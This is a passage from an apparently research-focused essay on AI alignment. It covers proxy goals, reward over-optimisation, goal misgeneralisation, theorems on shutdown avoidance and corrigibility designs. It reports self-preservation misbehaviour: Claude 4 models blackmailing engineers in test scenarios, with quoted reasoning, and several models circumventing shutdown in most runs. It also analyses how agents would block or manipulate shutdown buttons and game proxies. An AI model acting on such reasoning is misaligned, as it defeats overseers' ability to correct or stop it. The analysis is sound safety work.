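Neth also points out that a proxy could include every attribute and still get the trade-offs between them wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They define the frontier as the states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that, for any level of human value, some proxy that increases in every attribute leads to that level or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state that bad. In their example, an agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant has learned to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

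In the example with 100 attributes, every way of spending the whole budget is on the frontier, including spending all of it on one attribute. If the designer mistakenly adds up the units instead of their square roots, and gives one attribute a weight of 1.01 and the others a weight of 1, the agent puts all 100 units into the favoured attribute, for a true total of 10. That is far worse than the 99.5 from omitting an attribute, because the proxy ignores diminishing returns.

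A wrong weight does much less damage if the proxy has the right shape. In the logarithmic version, if the proxy gives the last attribute a tenth of its proper weight, the agent allocates about a tenth of a unit to it and the total falls by 1.4. Even at a hundredth of the proper weight, the total falls by only 3.6.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that match human values in nearly every state. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent could agree about the first three but value the crash at 1. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an agent that is wrong about only one of them could still choose a crash. For a continuous world, they prove that a proxy can be catastrophic no matter how rarely it differs noticeably from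 the true values.

The proof constructs a proxy goal by raising the value of the worst state in a narrow spike. By the state-by-state measure, this proxy is not close to the intended goal, because its error at the spike is as large as the whole range of values. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is not very natural, and that their results prove catastrophic proxies exist but not how likely training is to produce one. Their examples still show that a low error rate cannot replace a limit on the largest error.

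### Optimising a flawed proxy harder

Researchers have measured what happens to true reward as a language model optimises a slightly wrong proxy. In a common set-up, a large reward model stands in for a human judge, and its scores count as the true reward. The researchers train a smaller reward model on preference labels from the large one and use it as the proxy. A simple way to optimise the proxy is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger N means stronger optimisation.

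Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise the best-known result, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). True reward first rises with the square root of the distance between the optimised model's answers and the original model's, then levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

Aouad and colleagues then varied the amount of data behind the proxy, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and let N go up to 8,192. More data made the proxy safer to optimise, but with sharply diminishing returns. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. They conclude that designers should let the optimised model move further from the original as the data grow, but only in proportion to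 the logarithm of the amount.

Optimizing a proxy does not always reduce true reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for a broad class of methods, including the one that keeps the best of N answers, true reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that improved the proxy but not the true goal. Agreement between the model's explanations and the reference explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model copied the reference wording, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

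Evidence on the effect of capability is mixed. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), more capable agents often reach a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. But in one study it cites, the size of the optimised language model made little difference across the two sizes tested, and larger proxy models led to better results. In another, where models learned from preferences without a separate reward model, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

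These experiments show that over-optimisation is common, but they provide little evidence of how bad it can become. The true reward scores a single answer, and the model controls nothing beyond that answer. Khalaf and colleagues also assume that the true reward has upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic version.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues study theoretically how severe the harm can be. They assume that nearly all possible outcomes are worth about nothing and that the present state of the world is worth much more. An untrained robot falls over and leaves the world as it was. A superintelligent one brings about whichever outcome its objective ranks highest, which will probably be worthless unless the designers have supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the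 agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. The assumption about today's world plays the same role as Neth's Actual Balance. It is plausible when today's world is compared with outcomes picked at random, but less obviously so when it is compared with the outcomes that a carefully trained proxy ranks highest.

### Leaving the rest alone, or changing the proxy

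One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. In the example with 100 attributes, the omitted attribute would keep its unit and the robot would divide the other 99 units equally among the other attributes, which is the best outcome in both versions. But the robot must know which attributes to leave unchanged, and the designers could not list them.

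The other remedy is for the person to watch the robot and replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. With such a robot, the person gets the best guaranteed outcome by switching it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the logarithmic version, an attribute that has fallen to half a unit has a sensitivity of 2, against about 1 for the others, so the next proxy should include it. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes alone, and each proxy consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best state.

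Neth replies that designers use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters, but this procedure requires them to measure the sensitivity of every attribute. He suggests a weaker rule of stopping optimisation when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This rule requires that people can notice the decline, which may come late, and that the system lets them switch it off.

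*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated updates to the proxy on a small language model with 410 million parameters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences, though here a larger reward model stood in for the people. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected new preferences about the model's latest answers, retrained the proxy and optimised the model again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and pooling the data from all rounds helped most. For most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design tested.

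They also found that restarting each round from the original model was robust, whereas methods that built on the previous round's model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even though the proxy had improved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees assume that the robot can move resources back as easily as it took them away. Without that assumption, correcting the proxy may come too late to restore an attribute, such as community well-being, that the robot has already driven to its minimum.

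## Goals that match the intended one only in training

Collecting new preferences corrects a proxy only in situations the model has already met. A system can therefore end up with a goal that fits everything it did in training but differs widely from the intended reward in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar proved that, under certain assumptions, most such goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their theorem addresses the random-goals objection more directly than earlier theorems do, because it covers only goals consistent with training.

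### The goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar divide an environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. They assume that the agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. This goal may differ from the reward function its designers used.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation despite correct feedback in training.

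In the shutdown version of the problem, the agent arrives in a state it has never seen. One action shuts it down with certainty, and the others lead to rooms that are also new to it. No state has a negative reward, and shutdown gives its reward only once.

Some of the rooms are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them indefinitely. Let V be the expected number of visits to such a room, with later visits discounted. If the agent can enter the room on the next step and stay there, V is 1/(1 − gamma), or 100 when gamma is 0.99. For any recurrent room, V grows without limit as gamma approaches 1.

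### Swapping shutdown with a room

Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice. Then shutdown must be worth at least as much as going to any one room and returning to it forever:

reward of shutdown ≥ V × reward of the room

If V is above 1, shutdown has a higher reward than the room, unless both rewards are zero. Swapping the two rewards makes the agent stay on, because staying on is then worth V times the old shutdown reward, while shutting down is worth only the room's old reward. For example, with gamma at 0.99, a goal might give 50 for shutdown and 0.3 per step for a room the agent can enter at once. Staying on is worth 30, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, staying on is worth 5,000 and shutting down is worth 0.3.

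The swapped goal is still in the training-compatible set, as the closure condition requires, because the agent never visited either state. If the unswapped goal was the intended one, the swapped goal gives the right reward in every state the designers observed but is wrong by 49.7 in each of the two swapped states.

Let n be the number of rooms for which V is above 1. Shutdown's reward in the agent's goal can be swapped with that of any of these rooms, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in every orbit within the set avoid shutdown. With 99 such rooms, an orbit containing 1,000 goals that favour shutdown must also contain at least 99,000 that avoid it, so at least 99% of its goals avoid shutdown.

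A longer horizon raises n because it includes rooms that are further away. If the agent needs 100 steps to reach a room and can then stay there, V is gamma^99/(1 − gamma), which exceeds 1 only when gamma is above about 0.967.

### Separation, penalties and the one-off reward

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot return from the new state to any state it visited in training, and they ask for further work on relaxing this and their other assumptions. The theorem seems to me to need less than this. If the agent could return to familiar states, the swaps among unfamiliar ones would still work, and any reward in the familiar states would give the agent a further reason to avoid shutdown.

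Swapping rewards between unfamiliar states does not work if the agent could have entered those states during training and chose not to. Suppose a robot spent its training in a corridor that gave it a reward of 1 per step and never opened the door to a storeroom. With a long horizon, that behaviour was optimal only if the storeroom gives no more than about 1 per step. A goal that gives 50 for shutdown and 0.3 for the storeroom meets this condition. Swapping those two rewards violates it, because a robot that got 50 for the storeroom would have opened the door. So the unfamiliar states must be ones that the agent could not have reached in training, such as those involving an off switch installed later or an internet connection it did not have.

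Shutdown is also optimal less often than the ratio n/(n + 1) implies, because the agent receives its reward only once. Suppose each unseen reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, gamma is 0.99, and the agent can enter any room at once and stay. With a single room, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than 100 times the room's, which happens 0.5% of the time. The theorem guarantees only that this share is at most 50%. With 99 rooms, the chance that shutdown is optimal is one in 10^200.

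If shutdown gives its reward at every step, as it does in the fork, it is optimal when its reward is the highest of the 100, which happens 1% of the time. The theorem's figure is then about right. But the swap works reliably only for rooms where the agent can stay, because a room it can visit only every other step gives at most half of what shutdown would give with the same reward. As with the horizon thresholds for small errors, most of the extra incentive to stay on comes from the decision to count the shutdown reward only once.

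The swap no longer works if rewards can be negative. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −1, once, and the only room gives −0.5 per step. Staying on gives −50 in total, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown gives −0.5 and staying on gives −100, so it still shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar rule out such goals by assuming that no reward is negative. If only some rooms have negative rewards, an agent with 99 rooms to choose from will probably find one that doesn't. But a penalty at every step in every room would make shutting down the best choice for nearly every goal with a long horizon.

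### The uniform draw

To turn the theorem's count of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and Turner's later doubts about reward apply to this assumption.

A uniform draw from the training-compatible set implies that training teaches the agent nothing about states it has not seen. A robot that learned to stop when told to in a thousand offices would have a random preference about stopping in a factory. The experiments on misgeneralisation contradict this. If a new maze has 100 squares and the agent's goal gives each a random reward, the agent should settle in the upper right corner about one time in a hundred. The agent trained with cheese always in that corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. The corner goal belongs to the training-compatible set,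 so the experiment supports the claim that agents can learn unintended members of the set, but it counts against the claim that they learn them at random. The agent learned a simple pattern that had coincided with reward in training.

The draw also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad exploits this weakness in the Dreamland example. If switching off were counted as 99 separate states instead of one, the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown would fall from 99% to 50%.

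We can separate what the theorem contributes from what it assumes. Let q be the chance that the agent's training carries over, so that it still prefers shutdown in the new situation where its designers would want it to. Suppose that otherwise its goal is a uniform draw. Then

chance of avoiding shutdown ≥ (1 − q) × n/(n + 1)

| q | One room | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 9.9% |
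| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.99% |

The number of rooms can at most double the bound, while raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it tenfold. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the row for q = 0. Their argument is strongest when q is low, since the formula then gives an agent that probably resists shutdown even with a few options. But the theorem gives no evidence about the size of q. Failures to carry over also need not be random, since an agent that learned to value finishing tasks might avoid every shutdown that interrupts one.

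### Specified goals and broad training

The random-goals objection is weaker here than against the original theorems. Suppose an episode can last up to a million steps and each possible goal rewards stopping at one particular step. An agent with a randomly chosen goal will run for half a million steps on average, but a designer who wants it to stop at step 400 can reward it for stopping there. Designers can do this only for choices that come up in training, though, and the theorem concerns the ones that don't. For those, they have to rely on the agent generalizing what it learned the way they would.

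Thorstad accepts that goals will misgeneralise to some extent, but argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely and narrower in range as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of environments, much as it does in people. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad doubts that a language model trained on text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a mistake. He also notes that no known example comes close to the kind of misgeneralisation that would lead an agent to disempower humanity.

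In terms of the formula, broad training could help by making fewer states unfamiliar or by raising q. The first effect is weak, because even if training covers 90 of the 99 rooms, the remaining nine still guarantee that 90% of the open goals avoid shutdown. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on q, and the analogy with people gives it some support. His direct evidence is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would collect only keys, and it replied that this would defeat the purpose of the game. That answer shows that the model understood the game's purpose, but not what it would do while playing.

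### Low average error and high regret

Designers seldom know whether a learned reward is exactly right in the states they observed. They usually have an average error over some set of data, and a low average leaves even more room for bad goals than an exact match does. Let D(s) be the share of the data that comes from state s. The average error is then

sum over states of D(s) × |R(s) − R*(s)|

A state that supplies one data point in 10,000 can have an error of 10 while adding only 0.001 to this average. But an agent that optimises the learned reward will seek out that state if the error makes it attractive, and may spend all its time there. If shutdown has a margin of m per step under the intended reward, the errors must add up to at least m over all states before shutdown can stop being optimal. For an agent with a very long horizon, shutdown is certain to stay optimal only if the average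 error is below m times the smallest D(s). If m is 1 and the rarest state supplies one data point in 10,000, the average error must be below 0.0001. If the data omit some state altogether, the smallest D(s) is zero, and even an average error of zero doesn't guarantee that shutdown stays optimal.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about language models. The paper argues that the measure that matters is the value of the policy a learned reward produces, since prediction error on reference data says little about it. A common method maximises the learned reward while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model. The result has a simple form:

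new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(learned reward / temperature)

A lower temperature means a weaker penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose one bad answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and the learned reward wrongly gives it 10 while every other answer gets 0. The optimised model gives the bad answer about 2% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99.8% of the time at 0.5. The average error on the reference model's answers is 0.00001 in both cases, so a designer who checked only that would see no difference.

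Training can also accept an agent with the wrong goal when the states where that goal differs from the intended one are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that stops once the agent is close to optimal, since no real process finds the exact optimum. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in a hundred. An agent that always runs to the corner loses only 1% of the reward, so a training process that accepts anything within 2% of the best average can accept this agent. The paper proves that maximising average reward permits this kind of misgeneralisation when the new situations are ones where the two goals differ.

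As a remedy, the paper examines minimising the agent's regret in the worst maze instead of maximising its average reward. The corner-runner gets nothing in the rare mazes, so its worst-case regret is 100% and it fails by this standard. The paper proves that any policy close enough to optimal on this measure avoids misgeneralisation. However, the method only covers situations that the training process can produce, and Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown choice is not one of them.

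### Language models in situations unlike their training

Because much of the argument depends on q, it would help to know how far good behaviour extends beyond the situations seen in training. The best evidence comes from language models, though the tests measure their behaviour rather than their goals.

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being replaced. In one scenario, the model had the goal of serving American interests and learned that an employee who was having a secret affair was about to wipe it. In a typical response, the model reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability" and that using the affair was therefore the most effective approach. This is the standard argument for instrumental convergence, applied to a goal that sounds harmless. The model also noted that its plan could count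 as blackmail, so it had the moral understanding that Thorstad takes as grounds for optimism, but that understanding did not determine its choice.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely let the model act through software tools. They think that when the model could use such tools, it fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about rogue machines. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the agent's behaviour in unfamiliar states comes from human writing rather than a uniform draw, and could be better or worse depending on the stories.

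They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in various ways and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About as much, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
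| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. But they worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the rate was 19%.

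Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive the training. The training-compatible set would lead one to expect this drawback of such training. Using the blackmail test alone, a designer could not have told the two models apart.

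Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which targeted blackmail. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The researchers caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they can't rule out scenarios in which a model would still act harmfully.

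OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for a similar method. It compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In conversation tests, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. In tests where the model acted through tools, all three had about equal average scores.

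Either of two differences between the studies could explain why their results differ. Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted the model to have, and the later training in its persistence experiment reinforced the same behaviour. OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios, and the later training concerned unrelated skills. Neither study tested which difference explains the gap. Current models go through a great deal of training on other tasks, so OpenAI's study may be the more relevant warning for them.

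Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report fixes that carried over better. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each failure already had a public test, so the agents knew what they were trying to fix. The new conditions were therefore less novel than a situation nobody has thought to test.

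In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who leads research at Anthropic on what happens inside the models, gives the more general assessment that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Every goal in the training-compatible set produces the same behaviour in training, so watching that behaviour more closely cannot reveal which goal a system has learned. Researchers must either put the system in new situations or examine its internal workings. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable substitute, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2.

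## Whether designs for accepting shutdown survive small errors

Designers who can't tell which goal a system has learned would still be fairly safe if the system let them correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, and keeps its shutdown button working. But a design for corrigibility is also a goal, and training may miss it slightly. Whether the design still works then depends on how strongly the agent prefers accepting correction to avoiding it.

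### A payoff that has to be exact

Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button and two goals. The agent pursues an ordinary goal, which may contain mistakes, until someone presses the button, and then it receives a fixed payoff for shutting down. If the payoff is too small, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that the programmers press it.

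Suppose normal running is worth 100 to the agent, being shut down is worth S, and there is a 20% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can block the button completely or press it itself, and either action lowers its total by C. Leaving the button alone is then worth 80 + 0.2S, blocking it is worth 100 − C, and pressing it is worth S − C.

| Cost of tampering | Payoffs at which the agent leaves the button alone |
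|---|---|
| 10 | 50 to 112.5 |
| 1 | 95 to 101.25 |
| 0.1 | 99.5 to 100.125 |
| 0 | exactly 100, where it is indifferent |

Soares and colleagues note that the payoff has to be closer to the exact value when manipulation is easier. A more capable agent would presumably find manipulation easier, so this design tolerates less error as capability grows.

Utility indifference is a technique that sets the payoff automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with the example of an AI that people may need to destroy before it turns on them. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent receives a correction on top of its shutdown reward:

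correction = expected value of the ordinary goal if nobody presses the button − expected value of the shutdown goal if somebody does

The agent calculates both terms by its own standards, so mistakes in the ordinary goal do no harm here. An agent that overvalues clean floors gets compensation at the same inflated rate. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed and will not give up even a little value to change the chance of a press.

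The correction makes the agent exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but it protects only against errors that it takes into account. Suppose training also gives the agent a liking for running, worth 0.001 per step, which the correction leaves out. With a discount factor of 0.9999, running forever is worth 10 more than shutting down. If the button has a 20% chance of being pressed, the agent gains 2 in expectation by blocking it, and will block it if doing so sacrifices less than 2 in value.

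Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same fragility without any such liking. In Carey's example, the agent's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect from continuing once it has reached the button. If bypassing the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, it lets people shut it down. If bypassing the button slightly increases its reward, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts, it avoids shutdown. Recalculating the shutdown reward to keep the agent exactly indifferent would often leave its choice undefined. A rule to defer whenever indifferent would make it defer almost constantly, defeating the purpose of giving it autonomy.

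Exact indifference also has two faults even without any error. First, the agent will not accept any inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If it writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, for example, it will not spend even a moment programming the machines to stop when someone presses the button, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses under the shutdown goal.

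The second is that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its compensation for a press is 10. Building the arm is then worth 10, because the agent gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.

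### Thornley's theorems

The results of Soares and colleagues concern agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) reaches similar conclusions from weaker conditions. Its first theorem covers agents that, among other things, have consistent preferences, think at least one step ahead and do not care about tampering in itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

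The second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

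According to the third theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 now will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. Making the agent less patient would reduce how much it is willing to sacrifice, but would also make it less useful.

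Designers could try to train in a dislike of tampering, which would violate one of the first theorem's conditions. This leaves some room for error. If the agent treats tampering as being as bad as losing 10 units of utility, a small error in that figure matters only when the agent would gain close to 10 by tampering. Thornley objects that nobody can tell how general or strong the dislike is. An agent that learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button or mislead the person about to press it, and after training it might be able to gain far more by tampering than it ever could in training.

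Thornley suggests exploring incomplete preferences instead. An agent with a preferential gap between a short run and a long one prefers neither, and it can still prefer neither after one of them improves slightly, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the improved one. Small errors that would end indifference can therefore leave a preferential gap in place.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues tried to train agents to behave this way. They rewarded agents in small grid worlds for collecting coins efficiently whatever the length of the run, and for choosing among the available lengths at random. The agents scored close to the maximum on both. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 for randomness and a 60–40 split scores 0.97, so falling slightly short of the maximum shifts the odds a little but doesn't reverse a choice.

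This design reduces performance, because the agent presses a button that extends the run only about half the time, no matter how many more coins the longer run would let it collect. Thorstad considers this loss too great. The safety also seems limited to me, since an agent that chooses run lengths at random will postpone its shutdown about half the time when it loses nothing by doing so.

### Paying more than the exact amount

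Another way to avoid the tie is to make shutdown clearly better for the agent than running. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. Designers can then make the margin wide enough that slight errors elsewhere in the goal don't matter. But the agent now has a reason to cause its own shutdown, and Conitzer warns that it might first launch other powerful systems to make sure it stays off. The agent also gets the high payoff for shutting down whether or not anything has gone wrong, so in Carey's version even an agent with the correct goal shuts down and never does any work.

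Designers could instead reward the agent for serving its supervisor. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) models an agent, the "child", that has a rewarding activity of its own and a supervisor, the "mother", who interrupts it with requests. If the agent can switch the supervisor off, it does so once the reward for serving her falls below about 82% of the reward for its own activity. This leaves some room for error at first, but the agent will cross the threshold if it finds a new activity that is rewarding enough, so the reward for serving the supervisor would have to grow as well.

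*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes removing the agent's incentive to resist correction. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could freely reject any change to its goal, and uses those predictions to choose one step at a time. A later correction cannot make the present action look worse, because the prediction assumes that no correction takes effect. The paper presents this as a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method depends on the agent looking only one step ahead. If avoiding a correction would be worth 100 to a far-sighted agent, an agent that gives later reward a weight of 1% gains 1 by avoiding it, and will do so if it loses less than 1 in the process.

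### Deferring in order to learn

In all these designs the agent is sure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

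If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This depends on the person's decision carrying information about the action. If the off switch were triggered at random, the robot would do better to follow its own best guess.

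Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability h in either case, then

value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − h) − 0.1 × 10 × h = 0.9 − 1.9h

This is above 0 if h is below about 47%. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the bad case has a probability of only 1%. It then estimates that acting at once is worth 0.89 and deferring is worth 0.99 − 1.09h, so deferring seems better to it only if h is below about 9%.

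| Robot's estimate of the bad case | Deferring is best while the person errs less than | Otherwise the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 47% | switches itself off |
| 5% | 34% | acts without asking |
| 1% | 9% | acts without asking |
| 0.1% | 1% | acts without asking |

Small errors in the robot's estimates do little damage in this example. If the robot values the bad outcome at −9 instead of −10, the human error rate above which it stops deferring rises from 47% to 50%. With correct estimates and a person who errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth about 0.8 more than the next best option, whereas under utility indifference the options tie.

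The margin comes from the robot's doubt, though, and shrinks with it. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

incentive to defer = σ² × (how strongly the person's approval responds to the value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

A robot with no doubt has a variance of zero, so it defers only to a person who never errs. That can be the right behaviour, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But the formula uses the robot's own beliefs, so an overconfident robot will also refuse to defer to a competent adult. Designers could add artificial doubt, but a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value, and the loss grows with the number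 of actions it can choose from.

Thorstad uses similar reasoning against Thornley's theorems, which leave out what happens when someone asks the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent may also prefer to comply because it cares about people's wishes.

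Suppose running is worth 10 and a catastrophe −10,000, and that a request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.01% to 1%. The expected loss rises from 1 to 100, so the agent should now shut down. It would still shut down if it valued the catastrophe at only −2,000. An agent with fairly accurate values can be badly wrong about the size of the harm and still obey, as long as it treats the request as evidence of danger.

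Some evidence suggests that the wording of the request matters. Thorstad cites a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Explicitly telling them to allow the shutdown cut these rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared in the three models they tested once the prompt explained how to comply. None of the tasks involved serious harm, so they show little about how models would act in the cases Thorstad has in mind.

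### When the agent's model of people is wrong

Carey's main example gives the robot a plan that is worth 2 if the person is of one type and −50 if the person is of the other, with equal chances. In a tenth of cases, a sign error in the code makes the robot value the second outcome at 54, so it prefers the plan whichever type the person is. An order to shut down still reveals the person's type, but this no longer affects the robot's choice, so it ignores the order. The resulting losses are large enough to make the robot worse than useless on average.

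Whether this counts as a small error depends on the measure. It is a single wrong character in the code, but it shifts the value of one outcome by 104. If the robot had instead underestimated the harm and valued the outcome at −3, it would still obey, because it would infer from a shutdown order that the plan had negative value. Carey's example is therefore strong evidence about bugs but much weaker evidence about small errors in every reward.

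Leaving something out of the model is a more ordinary mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied robots that infer people's preferences from their orders, assuming that people care about a weighted sum of certain features. Suppose a vacuum-cleaning robot's model contains only speed, and its owner orders medium speed because the fast setting is noisy. The model can favor fast or slow, depending on whether speed counts as good or bad, but no weight on speed makes medium the single best choice, so the robot treats a sensible order as a mistake.

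In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than fully obedient ones. Designers who are unsure which features people care about should therefore err toward including extra ones.

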